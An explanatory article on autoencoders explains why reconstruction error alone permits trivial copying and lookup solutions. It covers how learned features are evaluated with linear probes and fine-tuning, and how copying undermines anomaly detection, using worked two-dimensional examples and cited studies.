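# Why reconstruction alone does not produce useful features: the copying solution in autoencoders and the constraints used against it

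## What is an autoencoder, and when are its features useful?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its input. Its encoder computes a code from the input, and its decoder computes the output from the code alone. The code is a list of numbers, the activations of an internal layer. People use autoencoders to compress data, search large collections of documents and flag unusual cases, but machine-learning researchers have mainly used them to produce codes that make another task easier to learn, such as recognising what a photograph shows.

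The simplest autoencoder has one layer on each side. An input x is a vector of d numbers (for an image, the brightness of its d pixels), and each of those numbers is an input coordinate. In the form that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, start from, the encoder computes

h = s(Wx + b)

and the decoder computes the reconstruction

x̂ = W′h + b′.

W has one row of weights for each unit of the code. Each unit uses its row to take a weighted sum of the input coordinates, adds a constant from b, and applies the nonlinear function s to the result. In their experiments s is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number t to a value between 0 and 1. The decoder takes weighted sums of the code in the same way. A learned feature is what one unit of the code responds to, or one direction in the space of codes.

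Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from its input, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this reconstruction error. The usual measure is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over the examples. For inputs between 0 and 1, many people instead use cross-entropy, a measure borrowed from classification. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, uses derivatives to show that both measures are smallest when the output equals the input.

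An autoencoder's code is undercomplete if it has fewer dimensions than the input and overcomplete if it has more. Michelucci trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With a code of only 16 numbers, the reconstructions were blurry but nearly always legible. With 64 numbers they were much better, and with 8 some came back as the wrong digit, with a 4 turned into a 9 and a 2 into something like a 3. An overcomplete code has enough room for the network to reach zero error just by copying the input.

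### A two-dimensional example

A data set small enough to draw is easier to reason about by hand than images. In this example, the data are points in a plane that form an elongated cloud around zero, with variance 9 along the diagonal that runs up and to the right and variance 1 along the perpendicular direction. The two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, then each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. A point with a large x₁ usually has a large x₂ too.

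The variance along a direction at angle θ from the diagonal is 9cos²θ + sin²θ. It is 9 on the diagonal, 5 along either coordinate axis (θ = 45°) and 1 at right angles to the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, here the diagonal. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and in a plane there is only one. With more dimensions the procedure continues in the same way, and the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) describes principal component analysis as finding these directions and representing each data point by its coordinates along them.

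The point (4, 2) has coordinate 6/√2, about 4.24, along the diagonal and 2/√2, about 1.41, across it. Together, these coordinates reconstruct the point exactly. The first alone gives (3, 3), a squared error of 2. Over the whole cloud, the average squared error of a code that keeps only one of these coordinates is the variance along the direction it drops, which is 1 if it keeps the diagonal coordinate and 9 if it keeps the other. Storing the raw coordinate x₁ and guessing x₂ as 0.8x₁ gives an average squared error of 1.8.

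### Why train a network to output what it was given?

People train an autoencoder for its code rather than its output, which only reconstructs an input they already have. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, for example, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) discard the decoder after training and use only the encoder to recognise objects.

People train autoencoders to learn features because labels are scarce. A label is an answer that somebody has to supply, such as the name of the object in a photograph. He and colleagues note that current models easily overfit a million images and begin to need hundreds of millions of labelled ones, which are often not public. Unlabelled images are easier to get, and an autoencoder can train on them alone because each input is also its own target.

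Autoencoders date to the 1980s, when they were also called autoassociators. In their work on backpropagation (the algorithm that computes how each weight affects the error), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network on a problem from Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski. The network had to reproduce eight patterns, each with one of eight bits switched on, through only three hidden units. Three binary units have eight states, one for each pattern, and the network often found a binary code, although in the run they print some units settled on 0.5. Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987), in *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, passed 8×8 patches of a photograph through 16 hidden units and could then store the image at about one bit per pixel instead of eight, with little visible loss. They also noted that an algorithm built for supervised learning becomes, in effect, unsupervised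 when the target is the input.

Deep autoencoders were hard to train for a long time. Hinton and Salakhutdinov report that a very deep autoencoder with random starting weights ended up producing the average of the training data for every input, however long they trained it. In 2006 they addressed this by pretraining the network one layer at a time, using a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder called a restricted Boltzmann machine, and then training the whole network. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues found in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that ordinary autoencoders could replace those machines with similar results. The masked autoencoders of He and colleagues, which are trained to fill in removed image patches, revived pretraining with autoencoders for large vision models. More recently, interpretability researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations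 of language models. Their aim is somewhat different, since they want to read the learned features to find out what the language model is computing.

Pretraining without labels relies on the assumption, stated in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), that some of the factors that produce the data also account for much of what a later task must predict. Such pretraining has often helped. In Hinton and Salakhutdinov's digit experiments, it lowered a classifier's error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They attributed the improvement to most of the information in the weights coming from the images, with the labels adjusting the weights only slightly.

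Pretraining without labels can also help only in part. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues used a deep network to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from averages of past returns. Its test error was 43.0% without pretraining, 35.8% after pretraining a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines without labels, and 31.4% when the pretraining also used labels. Past prices seem to have a lot of structure that is unrelated to the next month's return.

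### What counts as useful

Vincent and colleagues offer a working definition: "A good representation is one that will yield a better performing classifier". More fully, a code is good if it helps a system reach higher performance on the tasks of interest, and reach it quickly, compared with a system that never learned the code. The definition therefore depends on a task from outside the autoencoder. Bengio, Courville and Vincent add a more ambitious definition, that a good code captures the underlying factors that generated the input. This is probably closer to what people hope for, but it is much harder to check, since nobody has a list of the true factors for a photograph.

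The cloud in the plane shows that the code with the lower reconstruction error is not always the more useful one. Suppose a later task is to tell which side of the diagonal a point lies on. The one-number code with the lowest error, 1, has dropped the coordinate needed for this task, so a classifier that uses it can only guess. The code with error 9 solves the task perfectly. If the task is instead to tell whether a point lies in the upper or lower half of the diagonal, the code with error 1 solves it and the code with error 9 does not. Each code's reconstruction error is the same for both tasks, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately.

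The most common test is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier, which can only separate classes with flat boundaries, on the codes. Vincent and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with a linear support vector machine. Its error rate was 5.33% on raw pixels, and 1.49%, 1.24% and 1.20% on the codes from the first, second and third layers of a stack of denoising autoencoders, which receive a corrupted input and must output the clean one. When they gave the same architecture random weights, performance got worse from layer to layer, so the improvement came from what the network had learned and not from the nonlinear layers alone.

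A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a code, not how much information the code holds. A copy of the pixels loses no information, yet it would give the same 5.33% error as the pixels themselves. When Vincent and colleagues used a classifier that can draw curved boundaries instead, the error was 1.40% on raw pixels and 0.95% on the third-layer code. A stronger classifier could therefore get much of the gain seen under the linear probe directly from the pixels.

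Fine-tuning is the other standard test. The researcher starts with the encoder's weights, trains the entire network on the labelled task, and compares it with the same network trained from scratch. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, He and colleagues report that a large image model reached 82.5% accuracy when trained from scratch with a carefully tuned recipe and 200 passes through the data. After masked pretraining, it reached 84.9% with only 50 passes of fine-tuning.

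Fine-tuning and linear probing can give quite different results for the same change. He et al. varied the depth of the decoder, which they later discard. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly moved, from 84.8% with one block to 84.9% with eight, while linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. They attribute this to the encoder's last layers specialising in reconstruction, which fine-tuning can correct but a linear probe cannot. *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the two results as "somewhat uncorrelated" for masked image models, and then concentrates on fine-tuning. A claim that one method learns better features than another therefore means little without knowing which test was used.

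Fine-tuning gives the highest accuracy but takes the most computation (*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, 2025), so tests on frozen encoders remain popular. The one that takes the least computation trains nothing and gives each image the label most common among the images with the nearest codes. The most demanding are attentive probes, which use the separate vector that modern image networks produce for each patch of an image and learn how much weight to give each patch before classifying. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses both linear and attentive probes to compare masked autoencoders with joint-embedding methods, which train the encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of an image, without reconstructing anything. The same methods are used well beyond photographs,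 as in *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026), which applies linear probing, attentive probing, fine-tuning and training from scratch to spectra of scattered light.

Because the usefulness of features depends on the task, good results on one task are weak evidence that they are useful in general. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests its frozen encoders on classifying whole images and on segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). An encoder can do well on the first task even if its features for individual patches carry little information. As evidence in favour of learned representations, Bengio, Courville and Vincent note that such methods won two public challenges in 2011 on transferring knowledge from one task to another.

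A more direct way to judge features is to look at them. Each unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its row of W can be displayed as a small picture of the pattern that excites it. Vincent and colleagues do this at length, but they call it qualitative and keep it apart from their classification results. It is a weaker test than classification because it works well only for the first layer and for data that make sense as pictures, and because whether a pattern is "interesting" is the viewer's opinion.

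Pictures of the weights can also mislead by making equivalent codes look unrelated. When Cottrell and colleagues displayed the weights of eight hidden units, they found no obvious way to order the units, which all had about the same variance. Principal components have a clear order, with variances that fall off steeply. Cottrell and colleagues still conjectured that the hidden units covered the same space as the first few principal components, only rotated. If so, a linear probe could do equally well on either code, because every flat boundary in one has an exact counterpart in the other. The same is true of the cloud in the plane. Its raw and principal coordinates differ by a 45-degree rotation, so any line that separates two classes in one corresponds to a line that separates them in the other.

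## Why is copying the input a perfect solution?

An autoencoder can use either the raw or the principal coordinates of the cloud as its code and reach zero error with both. The reason is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder, which leaves out the nonlinear function s. Its code is h = Wx and its output is W′h, so, leaving the constants b and b′ aside for a moment,

x̂ = W′Wx.

The output equals the input for every x when W′W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b′ cancels the effect of b. If the code is as wide as the input, W is square, and Vincent and colleagues note in a footnote that any invertible W then works, with W′ = W⁻¹. In that case, setting b′ = −W⁻¹b cancels b.

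### Two codes for the same cloud

Suppose the rows of W are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two code units are then the principal coordinates, and the point (4, 2) has the code (4.24, 1.41). W is its own inverse, so the decoder uses the same weights and computes (4.24 + 1.41)/√2 = 4 and (4.24 − 1.41)/√2 = 2.

If the rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, 2) instead, the same point has the code (6, 8). The rows of the inverse are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so the decoder recovers the point's coordinates as 2·6 − 8 = 4 and −6 + 8 = 2.

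Both autoencoders have zero error on every point, but their codes are quite different. The principal coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1. The units of the skewed code have variances 18 and 41 and a correlation of 0.994, so they are nearly duplicates. Even the raw coordinates are less correlated, at 0.8. Someone who wanted to know what the cloud looks like would much prefer the principal coordinates, but reconstruction error provides no basis for choosing them.

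Many other codes also give zero error. If we multiply the code of any zero-error autoencoder by an invertible matrix A and its decoder weights by A⁻¹, the output stays the same, since W′A⁻¹AW = W′W. A has 4 free entries for inputs in the plane and 614,656 for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Training does not move the weights from one of these solutions to another, because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to x̂ − x, which is zero for all of them.

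A linear probe trained on plenty of labels does equally well on every linear code in this family, just as it does on the raw and principal coordinates of the cloud, and it does no better on these codes than on the raw input.

Could a linear autoencoder reconstruct the cloud perfectly in some other way, without copying? It could not. Write D for W′W − I, so that Dx is the difference between output and input, and let u₁ and u₂ be the unit vectors along and across the diagonal. The average squared error is

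9‖Du₁‖² + ‖Du₂‖²,

which is zero only if D sends both vectors to zero, and then D is zero everywhere. The network therefore reproduces (100, −100) just as exactly as (4, 2), although the cloud has essentially no points out there. A cloud with variances 2 and 50, tilted some other way, would have the same perfect solutions, so the final weights contain no trace of the data. Only if the cloud were perfectly flat, with variance 0 across the diagonal, would there be perfect solutions that fail to copy the whole plane.

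A code wider than the input allows even more ways to reconstruct it exactly. If three units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, the decoder can take x₁ and x₂ from the first two and ignore the third, compute x₁ as the third minus the second, or mix the two methods.

### Sigmoid and ReLU units can copy too

Nonlinear units do not necessarily prevent this. A sigmoid squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output generally differs from its input, but close to zero it is almost a straight line, s(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. An encoder with small weights stays on that part of the curve.

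Suppose each code unit computes s(0.1x) for one input coordinate x. Because s is nearly linear near zero, the decoder can approximately recover x by multiplying the result by 40 and subtracting 20. For the point (4, 2), the code is (0.599, 0.550) and the output is (3.95, 1.99), a squared error of about 0.003, compared with 2 for the best single-number code. With encoder weights of 0.01 and decoder weights of 400, the error falls by another factor of about ten thousand. It never reaches zero, and a point far outside the range of the data would still be reconstructed badly, but for data within fixed bounds the error can be made arbitrarily small. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves more generally that networks with smooth activation functions can approximate the identity on a bounded region.

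This trick needs small encoder weights and large decoder weights. Many people tie the weights, forcing W′ to be the transpose of W, and Vincent and colleagues note that this makes it harder for the encoder to stay on the straight part without a high reconstruction error. Tying does not stop a linear autoencoder from copying, though, since the principal-coordinate code above already has tied weights.

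The most common nonlinear unit today is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, t): it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. One such unit loses the size of a negative number, but two can keep it, because

t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

for every number t. An encoder with four ReLU units can store the positive parts of x₁ and x₂ in two of them and the negative parts in the other two. The point (4, −2) then has the code (4, 0, 0, 2), and the decoder subtracts to get 4 and −2 back. This copy is exact, works at any distance from the cloud, and needs 2d units for d input coordinates. It even works with tied weights. For pixels between 0 and 1, which are never negative, d units are enough.

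Some image networks are deliberately built this way. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) describes a layer that keeps the positive and negative responses of each pattern detector as separate outputs, and shows that its input can be reconstructed from them. Zeros in a code are not by themselves a sign of learning, because in the four-unit example at least half of the units are zero for every input and the code is still a copy.

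### What the loss measures

Vincent and colleagues derive the same conclusion from information theory, in a form that does not depend on the type of unit. Let X be the input and Y the code. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees the code, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The data determine H(X), so a code with more mutual information is one that leaves less uncertainty about the input.

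H(X|Y) is hard to compute, because it depends on the true probability q(x|y) of each input given its code. The decoder supplies a substitute. Treat its output x̂ as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed variance σ², and let p(x|y) be the probability density that this curve assigns to the true input. On average, log p(x|y) can never exceed log q(x|y), since no guess at a distribution beats the distribution itself. And log p(x|y) is just −‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Putting these together gives

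I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − (average squared error)/(2σ²) + constant.

Every reduction in reconstruction error therefore raises a lower bound on the information that the code keeps. This sounds like a good argument for autoencoders, and it is also where the trouble lies, because setting Y = X already keeps everything. (For values with unlimited precision the mutual information of an exact copy can even be infinite, as Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, note. Pixels have a limited number of brightness levels, so H(X) is finite and a copy attains it.)

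A copy is only one of the codes that keep all the information in the input. In the eight-pattern problem of Rumelhart and colleagues, the input has an entropy of 3 bits if the patterns are equally likely. Three binary units can label the eight patterns in 8! = 40,320 ways. Every labelling keeps all 3 bits, and a decoder can recover the patterns from any of them, so minimizing reconstruction error does not move a network from one labelling to a better one.

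The reconstruction error still depends on which codes the decoder can undo. A linear decoder can undo a code only if weighted sums of the code's units, plus constants, give back the input. The four-unit ReLU code meets this condition, but a scrambled nonlinear code generally would not, and some error would remain. A very flexible decoder can invert almost any one-to-one code, so improving the decoder lets more codes reach the same near-zero error. I think this is easy to overlook, since the training curve shows a better decoder only as an improvement.

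Tschannen and colleagues tested how much codes that lose no information can differ in usefulness. They encoded the top halves of MNIST digits, which a linear classifier can classify from raw pixels with about 85% accuracy, using a network that is invertible whatever its weights are. When they trained the encoder so that the codes of the top and bottom halves of the same digit were easy to match, the linear classifier's accuracy rose above the pixel baseline, although the true mutual information between the codes could not change. When they trained the same kind of encoder to make its codes as hard as possible to classify linearly, accuracy fell well below the baseline, again with no loss of information. Each of these encoders would form a perfect autoencoder with its inverse as the decoder.

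They add a thought experiment with PNG, a lossless image format. A PNG file contains the whole image, yet a linear classifier that reads the compressed bits would probably do worse than one that reads the pixels. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this intuition by counting only the information that a limited class of predictors can extract. Its example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, although it cannot create ordinary mutual information. A good encoder creates usable information, but reconstruction error does not measure how much.

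### The lookup solution

A narrow code rules out exact copying of data that fill the input space, but a second trivial solution needs a code of only one number. A powerful nonlinear encoder could give the i-th training example the code i, and the decoder could map each i back to that example. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville describe this solution in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their deep-learning textbook, and Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) make the same point about a bottleneck with a single unit.

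An ordinary ReLU network can do this. Suppose three training points from the cloud are numbered, with (4, 2) as 1, (−3, −1) as 2 and (1, 2) as 3. The encoder can use x₁ alone, since its three values differ, and interpolate linearly between them, so that −3 gives 2, 1 gives 3 and 4 gives 1. The decoder interpolates linearly from (4, 2) to (−3, −1) to (1, 2) as the code goes from 1 to 3. With n training points, one hidden layer of n − 1 ReLU units is enough for the encoder, and another for the decoder. Precision is not an obstacle either, since 20 bits can number a million examples.

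The training error is zero. But a new point at (2.5, 2), halfway between two training points, has the code 2, and the decoder outputs (−3, −1), on the opposite side of the cloud. If a new point's code has nothing to do with its position, the output is an unrelated training example. The average squared error is then 20, twice that of a decoder that always outputs the centre of the cloud.

The table compares this three-point lookup with copying and with the code that keeps only the diagonal coordinate. The entries are squared errors.

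| Input | Copying | Lookup | Diagonal coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), a training point | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2.5, 2), a new point in the cloud | 0 | 39.25 | 0.125 |
| (3, −3), a point far outside the cloud | 0 | 22.4 | 18 |

In their review of representation learning, Bengio and colleagues write that a good autoencoder should have low error on new examples of the same kind and high error on most other inputs. Lookup fails the first requirement, so a researcher can catch it by measuring the error on held-out data. Copying has zero error on every input, so it passes that check even though it fails the second requirement.

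Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville say that this exact lookup scenario does not occur in practice, but they use it to show that a narrow code does not guarantee useful features if the encoder and decoder have too much capacity. The information argument does not rule out this solution, because training averages the reconstruction error over the training examples, and the number i completely identifies the input among those examples.

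### Is copying really a failure?

Steck, in *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (2020), calls copying the "trivial yet futile" solution. In the published NeurIPS reviews, the first reviewer objected that an autoencoder with a perfect identity mapping is "not necessarily useless", because its code could still be meaningful. Another reviewer also struggled for some time to see why the identity was a problem. The complaint is reasonable, because the network was trained to reproduce its input and copying does that.

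Perfect reconstruction and a useful code can go together. The principal coordinates of the cloud are one example. A much larger one is the image classifier in *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018), which discards no information before its final step. Each block splits the activations into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other, so subtracting the same function undoes the block. On ImageNet, the network had an error of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer network, but it had 181 million weights, compared with 26 million for the standard network. A version with 29 million weights had an error of 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that can discard information.

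But Jacobsen and colleagues trained their network on labels, which shaped the code. An autoencoder is trained only on reconstruction error, which is already zero when the code is just the pixels. If a copying autoencoder ends up with a good code, the cause is something else, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the path that training happened to take. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks end up with a plain copy.

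The same reviewer guessed that Steck meant something narrower, that the network predicts each coordinate from itself and ignores the others. Steck does define the problem this way, and the quality of the code hardly matters for Steck's application. The input there is a list of the items a user has chosen, such as films, with a 0 for everything else. A 0 may mean that the user dislikes the film or has never come across it. A recommender has to rank the films marked 0, but a perfect copy gives them all the same score for every invertible W, however meaningful the code.

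The harm from copying depends on what the autoencoder is for. Copying does little damage if a flexible classifier with plenty of labels uses the code, since the classifier in effect starts from the raw input and only the pretraining time is wasted. With few labels and a simple classifier, pretraining has to supply useful features that the classifier can't learn from the labels, and copying supplies none. Copying is worse still for the anomaly detection method that Bank and colleagues describe, which trains an autoencoder on normal cases and flags inputs with high reconstruction error. The point (3, −3) lies more than four standard deviations from the diagonal, but a copying autoencoder reproduces it without error and so fails to flag it.

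## Do trained autoencoders really copy?

Some trained autoencoders do copy. Others reach the same training error without copying, because a low error on the training examples does not determine what a network does with other inputs. Its behavior on those inputs depends on the training examples, the architecture and the starting weights.

The cloud in the plane shows how this happens. We can train a network that outputs Wx, where W is a matrix, by gradient descent on the single point (4, 2), starting from W = 0. Each update adds multiples of (4, 2) to the rows of W, so the network responds only to the part of an input that lies along (4, 2). Once the training error reaches zero, the network projects every input onto the line through the origin and (4, 2). It turns (3, −3) into (1.2, 0.6), and it turns (−2, 4), which is at right angles to the training point, into (0, 0). If we add a training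 point in another direction, such as (−3, −1), the only solution with zero error is W = I, so a network trained to zero error copies the whole plane.

*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a one-layer linear network whose weights start at zero learns to project its input onto the span of the training examples, the set of all their weighted sums. It copies every input only if the examples span the whole input space.

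### Why early overcomplete autoencoders gave usable features

This question arose when researchers began to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) reports that the 2007 experiments with this method included nonlinear autoencoders with more hidden units than inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights after every example or small batch). These autoencoders could have copied their inputs, yet their codes lowered a classifier's error.

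Bengio's explanation is that a sigmoid autoencoder can copy accurately only with large decoder weights. Training usually starts from small weights and changes them gradually, so if it stops early, the decoder weights never get that large. Early stopping thus acts much like a penalty on large weights. The network learns a code that works well only for inputs similar to the training examples, which is what people want from an autoencoder.

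This is plausible, but the published experiments do not test it cleanly. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, pretrained a network with sigmoid autoencoders of 500, 500 and 2,000 units on MNIST digits. Its test error was 1.41%, against 2.40% for a deep network without pretraining. Only the last autoencoder was overcomplete, and they tied the weights in all three to discourage copying. They also noticed that untied encoder and decoder weights tend to become similar up to a constant factor. This similarity would not rule out copying, since the sigmoid copy of the cloud has exactly this form, with a factor of 400.

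They also pretrained with a model that can't copy, because it predicts each pixel from all the other pixels and has no weight from a pixel to itself. The test error was 1.85%, so the autoencoders gave better starting weights. But this model was also simpler, with no hidden layer. However, Vincent and colleagues later found that the filters of an unconstrained overcomplete autoencoder looked random.

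### Wide ReLU networks can learn an exact copy

The argument about weights does not apply to ReLU units, which can copy exactly with weights of 1 and −1. Nguyen (2021), in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens*, worked out how an overcomplete autoencoder with tied weights behaves when it has very many hidden units. The data follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, like the cloud but in many dimensions. With ReLU units and no penalty on the weights, the error falls to zero and the network computes the identity.

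Because these data vary in every direction, a network with zero error has to copy all of them. The surprise is that training gets there at all, since Vincent and colleagues had expected tied weights to make copying costly. Nguyen traces the result to symmetry. The weight vectors start out random, with no preferred direction, and training keeps a form of this symmetry. For a unit with weights w there is then, roughly, another unit with weights −w, and with tied weights the two together contribute

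w·ReLU(w·x) − w·ReLU(−w·x) = (w·x)w,

which is linear in x. This is the trick of the four-unit ReLU code from the plane, spread over thousands of units. Every unit on its own is strongly nonlinear, but their sum is not.

Networks with tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1, learn only a restricted identity. The network's output points in the same direction as its input, but the output's length is scaled by a factor that depends on the input's length and equals 1 for inputs as long as the training examples. Nguyen trained such a network on 200-dimensional data with relative variances of 1.3 in 60 directions and 0.2 in the other 140. The error fell to zero on this data and on test data with variances of 0.6 and 0.5, which have the same total, but not on data with variances of 2 and 1.5. An anomaly detector built on this network would miss every anomaly that left the input's length unchanged.

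Nguyen agrees with the earlier account on one point. If training starts from small weights and stops early, even a ReLU autoencoder may not yet copy everything, because it may not have learned the directions in which the data vary least.

### One training image, many outcomes

At the other extreme, there may be far too little training data to force a network to learn to copy its inputs. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a single image, a handwritten 7, and then fed them other digits, pictures of clothes, geometric patterns and noise. They made every hidden layer wide enough to represent the identity function and used no weight decay. Every network learned to reproduce the 7.

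Some of the networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from the entire layer below. Others were convolutional, so each unit takes input from only a small window, here 5×5 pixels, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. The table also includes networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits.

| Network | Training images | Output for other inputs |
|---|---|---|
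| Fully connected, 1 layer | one 7 | a mixture of the 7 and noise |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | one 7 | close to the 7, whatever the input |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | one 7 | a close copy, except near the borders |
| Convolutional, medium depth | one 7 | roughly the edges in the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | one 7 | the 7, whatever the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | 60,000 digits | a fairly good copy, even of images that are not digits |
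| Fully connected, 1 or 10 layers | 60,000 digits | good copies of digits, poor ones of other images |

The one-layer fully connected network behaves like the single matrix in the plane, except that its weights start random instead of zero. It reproduces the part of an input that lies along the training image. Training doesn't change how the weights act on the rest of the input, so that part comes out as noise.

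A convolutional network learns much more from the same image, because each of the 784 windows in a 28×28 picture acts as a training example for a filter with only 25 weights. If the windows differ enough, the identity is the only filter that fits them all, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a single convolutional layer then learns it. Larger filters have more weights to determine, and when a filter was large enough to cover the whole image, the network again tended to output the 7 for every input.

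Deep convolutional networks stop copying because their random starting weights blur the image a little more at each layer. A simple classifier applied to the layers of an untrained 20-layer network finds almost nothing useful beyond the sixth. Training on a single image of a 7 apparently makes up for this by teaching the network to build the 7 without using the input. This is difficult because the filters are the same everywhere, so only the borders of the image provide information about position. Zhang and colleagues show the 7 growing inwards from the borders, layer by layer.

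Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a linear convolutional network with 3×3 filters needs at least s − 1 layers to memorise an arbitrary s×s image, however many filters each layer has, because each layer moves information by only one pixel. For a 28×28 image, that is 27 layers. With 5×5 filters, which move information by two pixels, the same reasoning gives 14 layers, which is between the 5 layers at which the real networks copied and the 20 at which they did not. This agreement is only suggestive because the real networks were nonlinear.

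With 60,000 digits, the 20-layer network can no longer reach a low training error by producing one fixed output, so it learns to copy its input. The fully connected networks still fail to copy unfamiliar images, probably because the digits never vary in some directions of pixel space. For example, some pixels near the border are black in every digit.

Nguyen trained a tied ReLU autoencoder with 20,000 hidden units on MNIST digits, and after a million steps it also reproduced images that were not digits. Much of this copying may come from the architecture and the starting weights, with little contribution from the digits. Nguyen's formulas imply that a very wide ReLU network with tied random weights outputs a multiple of its input before any training. At this experiment's starting scale the multiple is about 3.1, so training only has to bring it down to 1.

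Zhang and colleagues call the identity "generalization" and the constant output "memorization" because they want to know whether a network finds the rule behind its training example. Neither result is much use to someone who wants features. Even when a network learned to copy, its middle layers did not hold copies of the input. A simple classifier that averages the labels of similar images made more errors on the middle layers than on the pixels, and its error fell again towards the output. The middle layers may have held information that this classifier missed, but a code that is harder to read than the pixels is not very useful.

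### Networks that pull inputs towards the training examples

A constant output is the lookup solution for a data set with one example. With more examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found behaviour between lookup and copying. They repeatedly fed an autoencoder's output back in as its next input. The images drifted towards training examples and stayed there, whereas a network that copied would have left them unchanged.

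This happens because the trained network is contractive near each training example, so an input close to the example comes out even closer. Suppose a network reproduces (4, 2) exactly and halves the distance to it from any nearby input. It sends (4.4, 2.2) to (4.2, 2.1), and a second pass gives (4.1, 2.05). A training example with this property is called an attractor.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder with 7 layers of 128 units on 100 MNIST digits. When they applied it repeatedly to test images, the result was almost always a training digit. With 14 layers and 20 training digits, a single pass turned an arbitrary image into one of the 20. A convolutional autoencoder trained on 10 small colour photographs did the same. In tests with 1,000 digits, wider and deeper networks returned to the training examples more often, even though a larger network can represent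 more ways of filling the space between examples. Stopping the training early did not remove the effect, so early stopping protects less against lookup than it seems to against copying.

Such a network can still reconstruct new data well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any set of n training examples with d coordinates, and any error above zero, there is a two-layer ReLU autoencoder with (n + 1)d hidden units that has an average error below that level on the data distribution and for which all the training examples are attractors. For data with one coordinate, such a function follows the line on which output equals input, except that it goes flat for a tiny stretch around each training example and then climbs steeply back to the line.

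The theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that gradient descent finds it, although trained networks that combine attractors with near-zero error have also been reported. The result makes held-out error a weaker check for a plain lookup solution, because the error can be very low while the network still stores its training examples in a form that anyone can recover by applying it repeatedly. Such a network nearly copies its input over most of the input space but acts as a lookup close to the training points. Most of these experiments used between 10 and 1,000 examples, so they give little idea of how strong the pull toward training examples is after training on millions.

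### Copying in text and in anomaly detection

Copying is often easier for text than for images. Many text networks produce one code vector per word and give the decoder attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted average of those vectors for each word it outputs. If all the weight goes to the vector at the same position, the decoder only has to turn each vector back into its word. This works for any sequence, even a random one such as "seven the under dog of", so such an autoencoder can reach zero error without learning anything about grammar or meaning. Making each vector small helps little if different words in the vocabulary still have distinguishable vectors.

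Factories use anomaly detection to find faulty products, usually by training a network to reconstruct normal products and flagging whatever it reconstructs badly. This fails when the network copies defects too. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that networks sometimes reconstruct defects perfectly, a problem researchers in this field call the identical shortcut. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) says that defects are missed as a result. A defect is usually a small change to a familiar object, so a network can reproduce it without being able to copy every input.

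Researchers disagree about which architectures are prone to copying. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) recount in *BoRAD* that ADTR's designers blamed convolutions for copying in anomaly detectors, since a filter one pixel wide with a weight of 1 is already a copy, and suggested that attention-based networks might avoid the problem. But *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) cites a systematic 2022 analysis by You and colleagues that found the problem in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Transformers, which are built on attention. The example from text makes the second view easier to believe, because attention to the same position is also a copy.

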